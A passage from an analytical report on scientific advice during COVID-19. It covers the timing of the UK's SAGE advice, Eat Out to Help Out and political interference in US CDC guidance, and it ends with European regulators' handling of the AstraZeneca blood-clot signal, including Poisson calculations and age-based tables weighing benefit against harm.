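| Less contact with friends and in shops | 23 March: needs improvement | 23 March (lockdown) |

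On these dates, ministers followed the science, and from 16 March they did so within hours. Most of the delay came earlier, while SAGE was waiting for better evidence.

Evans explains the wait using the idea of "externality" from another sociologist, Trevor Pinch, which describes how far a claim goes beyond what somebody has observed. On 25 February scientists could say with confidence that 13 people in the UK had tested positive. To say when the epidemic would peak, they had to add assumptions about how the virus spread and how people would behave. Scientists normally want much more evidence before they commit to a claim of that kind, but ministers needed such claims.

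SAGE had good reason to know that the evidence would come too late. On 3 February its modellers warned that accurate estimates would take "weeks and not days" once outbreaks in the UK were widespread. On 25 February SAGE agreed that more modelling was unlikely to change its conclusions in the short term, and that policy would have to rest on existing models and other countries' experience. Yet on 5 March it still treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to wait, seeing "no scientific grounds" for moving away from containment. On 13 March it found no strong scientific grounds either to hasten or to delay household isolation, but this time it treated the uncertainty as a reason to act and supported doing so as soon as possible.

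Evans calls the failure "primarily a political one". He accepts that the scientists could have given clearer warnings, but he puts more blame on ministers, who he says could have asked for the range of scientific opinion, how confident the scientists were in each view and what would follow if it was wrong. Instead, he argues, ministers let SAGE work towards consensus and certainty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government's unclear objectives, which supports part of his argument.

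Warren Pearce, who also studied the early advice, blames the scientists more, arguing that SAGE and its members played down the uncertainty in their estimates. Evans responds by listing occasions when the minutes acknowledged poor data and weak models. His dates are good evidence that ministers moved quickly once SAGE asked them to, but they cannot show who was to blame for SAGE not asking sooner. His verdict on that depends on his view that ministers are responsible for the questions they put to their advisers.

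### Political guesses in scientific advice

On 27 February SAGE considered a paper on how to slow the epidemic. Ministers could start with strict measures and lift them gradually, or start with a few and add more. The paper called this choice "a political decision". But by 10 March a revised version advised against starting with the strictest combination, because a large second wave could follow once the measures ended, and called a smaller set "ideal".

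That recommendation contained a political guess. The modellers had assumed that restrictions would last several months and then stop, but ministers decide how long restrictions last and whether to bring them back. On 16 March SPI-M-O considered a policy that alternated between stricter and looser rules for most of a year, and thought it could plausibly keep intensive care within capacity. The objection to strict measures had depended heavily on the assumption that they would end for good. SPI-M-O also made a political guess when it doubted whether politicians would accept a lockdown, and that doubt delayed its modelling of one.

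### Political staff at SAGE's meetings

Advisers would have to guess less if they heard from people close to ministers, but this could also bias their advice politically. The Guardian's list of people who had attended SAGE included Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner, a data scientist who worked with him in Downing Street and had worked on the Vote Leave campaign. Downing Street said they went to understand the scientific debate and that they occasionally asked questions or offered help. Sir David King objected that scientific advice should be free of political bias.

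Observers at SAGE could ask questions, so Cummings and Warner were not necessarily breaking any rule. But scientists are likely to read more into a question from the Prime Minister's most powerful aide than into the same question from a junior official. The minutes did not attribute remarks, so readers cannot tell whether either man influenced the discussion. Ministers could instead include the policies they would consider in a formal written question to advisers. Everyone on the committee would then have the same instructions, and an inquiry could read them.

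### Press conferences and the chart of 31 October 2020

Television viewers saw Vallance and Whitty beside the Prime Minister. Angela McLean thought this made the misunderstanding worse, because nobody on the platform represented the other evidence ministers had considered. An economist or a head teacher there would have made it clearer that ministers had more than infections to think about.

On 31 October 2020 Johnson used one of these press conferences to announce England's second lockdown. The government's public case included draft scenarios for the winter, the worst of which reached about 4,000 deaths a day. These were reasonable worst cases, which describe what would happen if nobody took countermeasures, rather than forecasts of what will happen. Whitty told the Inquiry that such scenarios "were not presented as predictions" but that people often took them that way. The government presented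 a worst case as a reason for locking down within days, so viewers could hardly have taken it otherwise.

Two days later the Daily Mail reported that the "apocalyptic forecast" could be five times too high. The worst day of the pandemic in the UK was 19 January 2021, when 1,490 people died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, according to Pym. That lower figure does not refute the scenario, because England had gone into lockdown twice more by then. The newspaper made a much better criticism when it reported that the scenario was already out of date before the government showed it. If deaths are already well below a worst case before new measures take effect, the modellers need to revise it and ministers should not use it to justify a lockdown.

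The modellers took most of the blame, although ministers chose the lockdown and the government chose to publicise the draft. Neil Ferguson said critics portrayed the modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

### Eat Out to Help Out

In August 2020 the government paid half the bill, up to £10 a person, for people who ate in at participating restaurants and pubs from Monday to Wednesday. Restaurant bookings on those days rose by more than half compared with the previous August.

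The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026) contains the Treasury's account of its reasons. Treasury officials designed the scheme with the tax authority in May and June, when they were extremely worried about mass unemployment. They relied on restaurants to follow the "Covid-Secure" precautions for reopening, which the government had drawn up with health and scientific experts. But advice on making restaurants safer does not cover the effects of a subsidy that encourages more people to eat in them.

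Nobody asked SAGE, Whitty or Vallance to analyse how Eat Out to Help Out would affect public health, according to evidence reported by openDemocracy. Vallance said he learned of the scheme on the day Sunak announced it, and so did Matt Hancock, the health secretary. PoliticsHome's *Government Ignored Scientists And Businesses With 'Eat Out To Help Out' Scheme* reports that Lee Cain, a former Downing Street communications director, told the Inquiry that the government had ignored advice from scientists and businesses. But Hallett, quoted by Pym, concluded that ministers had devised the scheme "in the absence of any scientific advice". Sunak and Johnson therefore had no estimate of the risk they were accepting, whereas ministers who overrule advice at least know what risk their advisers see.

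Vallance thought it "highly likely" that the restaurant subsidy scheme had contributed to deaths, and openDemocracy reports that academics later linked it to the second wave. Sunak replied that it prevented "devastating" job losses and was not responsible for that wave. Infections also rose that autumn in European countries that had not subsidised restaurant meals, so the scheme can hardly have caused the whole wave, but it could have added to it.

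The Treasury later defended the scheme's record. The Institute for Government's *The Treasury’s attempt to repair Eat Out to Help Out's reputation* described this defence as "policy-based evidence-making". A department is poorly placed to judge a policy it designed. The government could have had better evidence if it had started the discount in some areas two weeks before others and compared both jobs and infections. It also had nearly four weeks between the announcement on 8 July and the start on 3 August, which was enough time for SAGE to write a one-page assessment of the likely effect.

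### The short lockdown that SAGE proposed

On 21 September 2020 SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of measures to consider introducing immediately. The first was a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level. The list also included working from home, closing bars and restaurants, and moving university teaching online. SAGE added that ministers would need to consider the economic effects and other harms alongside its advice. This was much closer to the intended division of labour than the advice of early March, because the scientists offered options and left politicians to weigh them.

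The next day the government asked people to work from home if they could, but it did not order a short lockdown. It had already introduced the "rule of six", which limited the size of gatherings. According to the Inquiry's summary, reposted by Owl (2025) in *Covid Inquiry*, SAGE had warned that the restrictions ministers chose, such as the rule of six, were unlikely to be effective. In September and October, Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about whether to impose tougher restrictions. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice, and lasted four weeks.

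The Inquiry concluded that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. That caution is justified, because Wales began a two-week lockdown on 23 October and still had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. The Inquiry thinks this was probably because the Welsh Government acted late and then relaxed its rules faster than scientists advised. In Northern Ireland, ministers let restrictions lapse for a week, which coincided with a 25% rise in cases. Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by quickly imposing strict local rules. An early short lockdown in England would probably have delayed the rise in infections, but any lasting benefit would have depended on what ministers did next.

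Johnson was entitled to refuse. The Inquiry accepts that ministers need not always take scientific advice, but expects them to understand clearly why they are rejecting it and what will follow. The public could not judge whether Johnson had met that standard, because the government did not publish SAGE's shortlist until 12 October, three weeks after the meeting, and published no economic analysis with it. A page setting out the expected infections, the expected job losses and why he preferred one risk to the other would have let people disagree with him on the substance.

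### Can technical and political questions be separated?

Many scholars of science and policy, among them Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University, doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between the roles of advisers and ministers. At the regulators they have studied, the same people commission research, judge it and write the rules. Advisers constantly decide which risks are acceptable and which evidence is reliable, and they bring their own values to those decisions.

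Evans agrees that science is not free of values, but still thinks the distinction is useful. He separates a "technical phase", in which people should follow the norms of science, from a "political phase", in which they should follow those of democracy. The two can happen at the same time, and one person can take part in both. The phases differ in what people are trying to do and which methods their colleagues would accept as legitimate.

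The hardest case for Evans is deciding how much evidence is enough. As with WHO's alarms, the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A committee that says on 5 March that it has no scientific grounds for a change has already made that judgment, whether or not its members realize it. But advisers can return much of the judgment to ministers by telling them how likely it is that the virus is spreading widely, how many more infections a week's delay would cause if it is, and how much harm a week of restrictions would do if it isn't.

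In practice, ministers should start by stating an aim, such as keeping hospitals from running out of beds. Advisers should then describe several courses the epidemic might take and the risk of preparing for the wrong one. When ministers announce their choice, they should admit that the evidence was uncertain and defend the decision as their own.

If value judgements shape every part of the advice, as Jasanoff and others argue, the remedy is to let more people challenge it while the experts are still writing it. On school closures, teachers, parents and child health specialists would question the modellers' assumptions before the advice reached ministers. The Institute for Government's *The government must refresh its approach to decision making* proposes a more limited change, in which scientists would join top-level discussions without being expected to make policy, and ministers would consult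 people who know how social care or a testing system works.

Wider discussion takes time, which the government did not have in mid-March 2020, but writing down an aim and a range of estimates would have taken only hours. By June, when the Treasury was designing its restaurant discount, the government had time to consult scientists, restaurant owners and their staff. Governments could also discuss some questions before an emergency, such as whether schools should close before or after pubs. Either approach fails if politicians rewrite the experts' conclusions, as scientists at the CDC in the United States found in 2020.

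## Political interference at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

British ministers could reject SAGE's advice, but it was still recorded as SAGE's, and anyone could compare it with ministers' decisions once the minutes were public. That comparison is harder in the United States. The CDC is a permanent agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the President appoints and can dismiss its director. Its staff write guidance that states, schools, employers and churches use directly, and publish a scientific bulletin, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR). If White House staff change a sentence in CDC guidance, the public reads the result as the view of the CDC's scientists.

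Most of the evidence about 2020 comes from the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, whose Democratic majority published reports in June and October 2022. The majority had an obvious interest in making Donald Trump's administration look bad, and its choice of adjectives reflects that interest. But the reports quote emails, and much of the most damaging testimony comes from Trump's own appointees, including then CDC director Robert Redfield.

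### What politicians may ask of the agency

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, treats political influence as interference when it seeks to undermine an agency's impartiality, nonpartisanship and professional judgment. In May 2023 it asked eleven experts how to recognise such interference. According to GAO's *CARES Act* (2023), they thought a political appointee could properly ask an agency to speed up or prioritise a project, but not distort the science behind a decision. One expert added that politicians could weigh risks and trade-offs.

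The CDC stopped cruise ships from sailing in March 2020, and its director, Robert Redfield, wanted to extend the ban until March 2021. He said Vice President Mike Pence decided against the extension, after the industry had lobbied to end the ban. Pence may have chosen badly, but weighing infections against an industry's losses is a politician's job.

The other order, issued on 20 March 2020, used a public health law known as Title 42 to expel certain asylum seekers at the land borders, on the stated grounds that this was necessary to protect public health. Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's migration and quarantine division, said that people outside the agency had handed his team the order, and that the team could not substantiate the threat it described. He asked to be excused from working on it, and Redfield signed it. The order depended on a scientific finding that the CDC's specialists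 had not made, whatever other reasons a president may have for restricting migration.

### Guidance for churches, restaurants and schools

In April 2020 the CDC drafted advice for religious congregations and sent it to the White House for clearance. An official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, warned its director, Russell Vought, that he would not like the passage on communion. White House staff edited the draft, but the CDC did not accept all their edits. On 14 May the CDC published its other reopening guidance but, as instructed, left out the advice for congregations.

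On 21 May an aide to Kellyanne Conway, one of Trump's senior advisers, sent the CDC a revised version of the guidance. The next day Trump announced that the CDC was issuing guidance at his direction and told governors to let places of worship open "right now". The CDC's team, which had not known the announcement was coming, then posted a version that the White House had not fully cleared. On the evening of 23 May the White House contacted Jay Butler, who was managing the CDC's COVID-19 response, and his team replaced the posted version that night.

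An official at the Office of Management and Budget called the CDC's COVID-19 advice to churches "heavy handed", and President Trump argued that worship was essential. The CDC replaced the advice with a version that left out face coverings, online services and a suggestion to consider limiting choirs. Jay Butler, a senior CDC official, told his team that the new version "is not good public health". Robert Redfield, the agency's director, said the CDC had first posted the wrong version by mistake.

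Trump was entitled to decide that worship was worth some risk, but the size of that risk was a question of evidence, and the CDC already had evidence on singing. On 12 May the MMWR had described a choir practice in Washington State attended by 61 people. Afterwards, 53 of them, including the person who probably brought the virus, had confirmed or probable COVID-19. The White House could have kept the advice on choirs and still urged churches to open. The Subcommittee's account includes no correction of the church guidance while Trump was in office.

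OMB also asked the CDC to take social distancing out of its guidance for restaurants and bars, saying it was too prescriptive and would harm business. The CDC at first refused, then agreed to replace the specific distance with a link to another page that gave it. An American restaurant owner who read "Encourage social distancing" could not tell that the wording reflected a trade-off between health and business. By contrast, when British ministers relaxed their two-metre rule, they published their economic reasons and left SAGE's estimate of the risk unchanged.

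On 23 July the CDC's website carried a statement on the importance of reopening schools that autumn. Anne Schuchat, the agency's second-in-command, said the CDC "was handed this essentially to post". The case for reopening schools was respectable, and the President or the health secretary could have made it under their own name. In early 2021 Schuchat reviewed the website and found several guidance documents that the CDC had not primarily written. In February the agency took down one of them, a plan for reopening the country that had been online for ten months.

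### The August 2020 change to testing advice

In July 2020 the CDC advised everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person to get tested, even if they had no symptoms. Scott Atlas, a doctor and fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, joined the White House as an adviser to Trump at the end of that month. The Select Subcommittee used his memos and successive drafts to reconstruct what followed.

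- 3 August: Atlas wrote that mass testing was harmful, and that the government must not make testing a condition for opening anything.
- 5 August: he commented on a draft that said "You do not necessarily need a test" in three places, one of them addressed to people with symptoms. The edits also deleted advice that close contacts isolate for 14 days.
- 12 and 20 August: the White House Coronavirus Task Force, which Pence led, discussed the guidance.
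- 24 August: the CDC published it. Close contacts without symptoms did not necessarily need a test unless they were vulnerable, or a doctor or health official recommended one. The advice to isolate was missing.

Brett Giroir, the official in charge of testing, defended the change to the testing guidelines as a "CDC action". In KFF Health News' *White House Task Force Directed CDC To Weaken COVID Testing Guidelines*, a digest of press reports, he says the task force's doctors all signed off on it before political leaders saw it. Anthony Fauci, one of those doctors, said he had not. He was under general anaesthetic for vocal cord surgery on 20 August, when the task force approved the guidance, according to Good Morning America. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, said she had told the task force she disagreed. Giroir recalled that she was neutral at first.

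Redfield also opposed the change but gave way, because Pence wanted the doctors to agree and most of the task force had come to agree with Atlas. He thought he had "outmaneuvered" Atlas by adding the exception for people whose doctors recommended a test, since no doctor would advise against one. Within two days he saw that the public had not read it that way. One drawback of seeking a single agreed answer was that the document looked like consensus and hid the objections of the agency's own director.

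Atlas's reasons were not all political. He argued that positive tests sent low-risk people into quarantine and kept schools and businesses shut. Birx wrote in an email on 11 August that he also thought finding cases was bad for Trump's re-election, but this is her summary of his views, and she was his chief opponent in the White House. A government with too few tests could reasonably have reserved them for the sick and the vulnerable, as long as it gave the shortage as its reason. Leaving out the advice to isolate is much harder to defend, because isolation matters more if an exposed person does not get tested. Giroir said that his final version included this advice and that he did not know who had removed it.

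The change quickly drew objections. KFF Health News' *Backlash Prompts CDC Director To Soften New Testing Guidance* (2020) reported that by 28 August Redfield was saying all close contacts could consider a test. On 3 September medical and public health groups, including the AAFP, which represents American family doctors, asked Pence to reconsider. On 18 September, 25 days after the change, the CDC again told all close contacts that they needed a test and should isolate. Redfield, Birx and senior CDC scientist Henry Walke wrote the correction over Atlas's objections.

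Birx blamed the August guidance for a "dramatic decline" in testing. Testing would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because infections had been falling since late July and fewer people felt ill. Comparing states that adopted the new advice with states that publicly rejected it would give a better estimate of its effect.

### Edits and delays to the MMWR

Before the pandemic, officials outside the CDC saw only the titles of forthcoming MMWR articles. In May 2020 Schuchat published one on how the virus had spread early in the year. Two senior CDC staff told the Subcommittee that the health secretary, Alex Azar, was angry that the article did not conclude that the government had done everything it could. They said he threatened to have HHS take over approval of the MMWR. The CDC then began sending summaries of articles to political appointees at HHS, but CDC officials told GAO that this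 was because the whole government was working on the pandemic and needed the information.

The recipients included Michael Caputo, a political ally of Trump who ran HHS's public affairs office, and his adviser Paul Alexander. When he subpoenaed Redfield and Azar, Clyburn (2020), the Subcommittee's chairman, wrote that Caputo and Alexander had been trying to influence or block reports for months. The Subcommittee eventually counted 19 reports that appointees had tried to change, delay or rebut, of which one was an urgent alert to doctors and the rest were MMWR articles. The appointees succeeded with at least five of the 19. The table gives four examples.

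| Report | What appointees did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on a dangerous inflammatory illness in children | Caputo told the CDC to hold it; Alexander played down the link to COVID-19 | Published on 14 May, a day late |
| Early spread of the virus in the US | Alexander asked for a new title and praise for the government's measures | The title described "limited" early spread; the CDC did not add the praise |
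| Rise in prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug | Alexander wrote of "shelving" it; his office drafted an article attacking the authors | Planned for 30 June, published on 4 September |
| Outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia | Alexander criticised the summary; Redfield and HHS delayed publication | The CDC cut a reference to schools and published two days late, just after Redfield had testified to Congress |

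Alexander said he wanted the reports to be complete and balanced. Outside criticism can improve a draft, and the MMWR's editor, Charlotte Kent, told him his comments on the Georgia article were "thoughtful". But in his emails he described articles as "hit pieces on the administration", and in one he wrote that Redfield had to start firing people in large numbers. Editors cannot treat comments as ordinary peer review when they come from someone close to the people who control their jobs. Redfield did not always protect the editors. When Alexander worried that press materials on the early spread would make people ask why Trump had not closed travel from Europe sooner, Redfield replied, "I agree with Paul."

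On 8 August Alexander emailed a demand that all MMWR reports stop immediately until he could read and change them. Christine Casey, another editor, said her superior told her to delete the email and that she understood the order came from Redfield. She printed a copy first. Redfield said he had only told staff to ignore Alexander. Alonso-Zaldivar's *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread* quotes HHS's reply that Kent's copy "was never deleted – it was archived."

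CDC officials told the Subcommittee that the MMWR's scientific integrity had survived. This seems right for the data, since the successful changes in the table affected titles, framing and dates. But delay can also do harm, and the hydroxychloroquine article, which reported an 80-fold rise in prescriptions for a drug that had not been shown to work against COVID-19, reached doctors nine weeks later than planned. The harm was probably limited, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already withdrawn its emergency authorisation of the drug in June.

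Alexander's influence ended after a reporter from the news site Politico asked HHS about him on 9 September. Two days later the CDC took him off the list of people who received summaries, and on 16 September HHS announced that he had left. The old rule, under which outsiders saw only titles, returned on 20 January 2021, the day Joe Biden took office.

### Complaints against the Biden administration

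In February 2021 White House and CDC officials met teachers' unions about reopening schools. One union then suggested wording that the CDC included in its guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) later cited this as a reason to change the rules for government science. The manager of the CDC's COVID-19 response testified that adopting a stakeholder's wording was "uncommon". Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director at the time, testified that working with the unions was appropriate and that the agency had sought input from more than 50 organisations.

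GAO's experts thought the CDC was right to consult teachers, who had to work in the schools, but objected that it had not been open about whom it consulted. The same objection applies to the CDC's April 2020 advice to a South Dakota pork plant with a large outbreak. Trump's officials weakened that advice in coordination with executives of Smithfield Foods, which owned the plant. Unions and companies both know things about workplaces that epidemiologists don't, and both have interests to protect. Publishing their suggested edits next to the final text would let readers judge whether the CDC had accepted information or given in to pressure.

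Biden's officials also announced in 2021 that COVID-19 booster shots would soon be available to all vaccinated adults, before the FDA and the CDC's advisers had reviewed the evidence. Members of the advisory committee doubted that the data supported boosters for everyone, and Walensky's final recommendations differed in part from theirs. She had the authority to depart from their advice, but the early announcement made it hard to tell whether she had weighed the evidence differently or was keeping a White House promise.

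### Vaccine advice in 2025 and 2026

On 27 May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary in Trump's second administration, announced that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. He did not wait for the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who normally review the evidence first. The change was defensible for children, since countries such as the UK had already stopped offering them routine doses. It was harder to defend for pregnant women, because a week earlier the FDA's leaders had listed pregnancy among the conditions that raise the risk of severe illness.

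On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public confidence in it. His eight initial replacements included Martin Kulldorff, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, and Cody Meissner. Both were among four doctors Atlas had brought to meet Trump in August 2020, as was Jay Bhattacharya, who later became the CDC's acting head. In September 2025 the new committee voted to leave COVID-19 vaccination to individual decisions, and the CDC adopted that advice in October.

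A conflict of interest is a legitimate reason to remove the adviser who has it, but not to dismiss every adviser. A ban on current personal payments from drug companies would have removed only one member from WHO's 2009 committee. Kennedy could have published each adviser's ties and dismissed only those who broke a stated rule.

The White House removed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, on 27 August 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest. Monarez told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval and said she had told him she was not trustworthy. If her account is right, Kennedy interfered by asking her to endorse recommendations before the committee had made them.

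The disruption has continued. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' objections to new rules for the committee. Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the recommendation process had stopped producing decisions by September.

### Trust in the CDC

In KFF's polls, the share of American adults who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for information about the coronavirus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. About four in ten people in the September poll thought the agency was paying too much attention to politics when it issued guidelines. In September 2025, 50% trusted it for information about vaccines, down from 57% in July. The 2020 and 2025 questions differ, so the figures can be compared only within each year.

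Political interference is a plausible cause of both falls, but these polls cannot separate it from other causes. By September 2020 Americans had also seen the CDC change its advice on masks and send out faulty tests. Pollsters could learn more by surveying the same people before and after each dispute and asking whether they had heard of it. Doctors have noticed the change too. In November 2026, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, an article in the Infectious Diseases Society of America's IDSA Reporter, quoted advice to check what the CDC publishes against other sources.

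### Which safeguards worked

Formal procedures did little to expose political interference in 2020. GAO asked the CDC and three other health agencies for every internal allegation of political interference since 2010, and they had none. But in interviews and through a confidential hotline, employees described incidents they had seen and not reported. They feared retaliation, did not know how to report, or assumed their leaders already knew, according to GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022). The lack of formal allegations was therefore not evidence that no interference had occurred. GAO interviewed only 16 people and did not verify their accounts, so it could not measure how common interference was.

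The CDC adopted a policy that defined and prohibited political interference in October 2024. Optional training on how to report it began in January 2025, and GAO found that 131 CDC employees had taken it by March, in an agency with more than 10,000 staff. In May 2025 Trump revoked the scientific integrity policies issued under Biden and told agencies to restore those in force on 19 January 2021. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) notes that a "senior appointee" in each agency will administer enforcement of the new rules. Scientists who report pressure from a political appointee may therefore have to rely on another appointee to enforce the rules.

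Public exposure worked much better. Doctors' protests helped reverse the testing advice within four weeks, and a single press enquiry did more to stop Alexander than months of complaints inside the CDC. Both depended on outsiders finding out. Butler's team listed every change to the church guidance, but the guidance stayed in place because the list was in an internal email. GAO's experts proposed that agencies announce when a political official stops, delays or alters a normal process. A note naming who changed a document would take minutes to write, though some warned that more openness could slow decisions and make officials less frank.

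Redfield thought the CDC needed more independence. Fewer political appointees or a fixed term for the director would make the agency harder to pressure, but also harder for voters to change if it performs badly. Disclosure would not have stopped Kennedy from dismissing the vaccine committee in 2025, because he did so openly and had the power to choose its members. Congress could limit that power by giving members fixed terms that a health secretary could end early only for cause.

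## How regulators judged the AstraZeneca blood-clot signal in 2021

In March 2021, European governments read much the same reports about AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and made different decisions. A few people had developed blood clots, often in the brain, within about two weeks of an injection. They were also short of platelets, the blood components that help clots form, which is odd because people with few platelets usually bleed. Regulators call a pattern like this a safety signal. Governments had to decide, during a deadly epidemic, whether to stop using the vaccine because of a few cases or keep using it while they waited for firmer evidence.

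### From the first reports to 7 April

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received the first British reports in February through the Yellow Card scheme, which lets doctors and patients report suspected side effects. The British dates below come from the witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry by June Raine, the MHRA's chief executive at the time.

- 25 February: the MHRA's expert advisers considered three reports, one of them fatal, after about 8.4 million doses. They advised close monitoring and no other action.
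- 10 March: the EMA (2021), the European Medicines Agency, saw no specific problem with a batch that Austria had suspended after a vaccinated person died with multiple clots.
- 11 March: Denmark paused the vaccine after a 60-year-old woman died with clots, bleeding and a low platelet count. The EMA replied that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population.
- 12 March: Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, still considered the number of German brain clots normal.
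- 15 March: two more cases took the German total to seven, three of them fatal. Germany paused the vaccine, and so did France, Italy and Spain, as The Nomad Today's *Germany, France, Italy, Spain also suspend AstraZeneca vaccinations* (2021) reported.
- 18 March: the EMA and the MHRA both said that a link was possible but unproven, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The MHRA told people to seek medical help for a headache lasting more than four days after vaccination.
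- 19 March: Germany and Italy resumed vaccination.
- 30 March: Germany limited the vaccine to people aged 60 and over.
- 31 March: the EMA said in *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* that its review had not identified any specific risk factor, such as age.
- 7 April: the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect but set no age limit. The MHRA reported 79 British cases, 19 of them fatal, or about four for every million people vaccinated. The UK's vaccination committee advised offering healthy people under 30 a different vaccine.

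A week later Denmark, which had never resumed, dropped the vaccine from its programme.

### Who decided what

The MHRA decides whether to authorise a vaccine in the UK, with advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, and the EMA assesses vaccines for the European Union. A vaccination committee then recommends who should get which vaccine. The UK's committee, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), can compare vaccines and take supply into account. Ministers normally make the final decision, though the Danish Health Authority announced Denmark's pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations.

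On 27 March the Commission discussed whether to do more to limit the risk, because another vaccine did not seem to cause these clots as often. It decided to judge the AstraZeneca vaccine on its own, and Raine told the Inquiry that medicines law contains no test of comparative safety. That left only the JCVI able to compare the vaccines. The comparison was essential for a healthy 25-year-old, because the alternative to an AstraZeneca dose was often a Pfizer dose some weeks later.

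Raine also pointed out that health authorities had suspended the vaccine in other countries, and that no medicines regulator had restricted its licence. The point about licences is correct, but regulators were less united than it suggests. Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, recommended the German pause, and the health minister, Jens Spahn, followed its advice.

### Comparing seven cases with one

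An observed-versus-expected analysis estimates how many vaccinated people would have had a brain clot anyway. It multiplies the number of people vaccinated by the normal yearly rate and by the fraction of a year in which a case would count as possibly linked. In its *FAQ* (2021), the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut used a period of 14 days after about 1.6 million vaccinations and expected about one case, but doctors had reported seven. The expected figure implies a normal rate of around 16 per million people a year.

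Chance alone can produce more cases than the average. Statisticians use the Poisson distribution to calculate how likely this is when events are rare and independent. If the average is 1, the probability of exactly *k* cases is 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. The probabilities of zero to six cases add up to 0.99992, so the probability of seven or more is about 0.00008, or 1 in 12,000. This is the probability of seeing so many cases if the vaccine is harmless, not the probability that the vaccine is harmless, which also depends on all the other evidence.

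The institute explained that the total had not exceeded the expected number on Friday, but that two more cases on Monday 15 March had lifted it well above. If the other five cases were already on file on Friday, the same calculation gives a chance of roughly 1 in 270 of seeing that many, which is hard to call normal. The institute may have been using a different expected number on Friday, or may not yet have linked all five cases.

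The result also depends heavily on which cases an analyst counts. On 11 March the EMA had 30 reports of clots of any kind among nearly 5 million vaccinated people. DocCheck, a German medical site, described Danish research suggesting that 5 million adults would normally have about 169 clots in their veins every week. The 30 reports were so far below this that doctors cannot have been reporting most ordinary clots, so the count could not have shown that the vaccine was safe.

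A week later the agency looked at the rare types of clot separately. The EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reported that people under 50 had 12 brain clots, compared with an expected 1.35, and five cases of clotting in many vessels at once, compared with fewer than one expected. By a Poisson calculation, that many brain clots would occur by chance about once in 45 million times. Clots overall were still less common than expected, so the data could look reassuring or alarming depending on how broadly the analyst defined a case.

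### What could make the calculation wrong

Under-reporting hides cases, so the true excess may be larger than calculated. Publicity has the opposite effect. The MHRA knew of five British cases on 17 March and 79 two weeks later, and doctors who had heard the news were surely looking harder. Most of the 79 were also uncertain, with only nine confirmed and 14 probable under the definition the Commission agreed on 27 March. A clot with a low platelet count was a "possible" case. A "probable" case also needed a high level of D-dimer, a substance the body produces as it breaks clots down, and a "confirmed" case needed a particular antibody as well.

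The expected number of cases also depends on the age and sex of the people vaccinated. Several countries had given the vaccine mainly to younger people, including many women in health care and teaching. Young women have more brain clots than average, so an expected number based on the whole population would be too low. If the correct expected number for Germany was 2, the chance of seven or more cases rises to about 1 in 220, and if it was 3, to 1 in 30.

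The MHRA (2021) said in a paper of 31 March that nobody knew how often brain clots with low platelets occurred in unvaccinated people. The combination must be rarer than brain clots in general, so the expected number of cases like the German ones was probably well below 1. However, COVID-19 itself causes clots, so pre-pandemic rates may have been too low for 2021.

Regulators also watch for so many conditions after vaccination that a few will look unusual by chance. The best evidence against chance came from other countries. By 17 March the MHRA's advisers had five similar reports from Norway to consider alongside the British and German ones, and chance in Germany would not explain the Norwegian cases. The German patients had also all fallen ill between four and 16 days after vaccination, and the outside specialists the institute consulted agreed that they saw a pattern.

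### Weighing harm against benefit by age

A real side effect can still be worth risking if the disease is more dangerous. To compare the two risks, the MHRA worked with the Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to explain risk. The table gives figures for 100,000 people from the Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), assuming a low level of infection, roughly that of the UK in March.

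| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented over 16 weeks | Serious harms from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

At the Centre's low level of infection, 2 infections per 10,000 people, the benefit was about 70 times the harm for people in their sixties, but slightly smaller than the harm for people in their twenties. The benefit grows with the amount of virus around, while the harm stays the same. At the medium level, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties prevented 2.2 admissions, twice the number of serious harms. For that age group, the benefit and harm would have been equal at just under 3 infections per 10,000 people.

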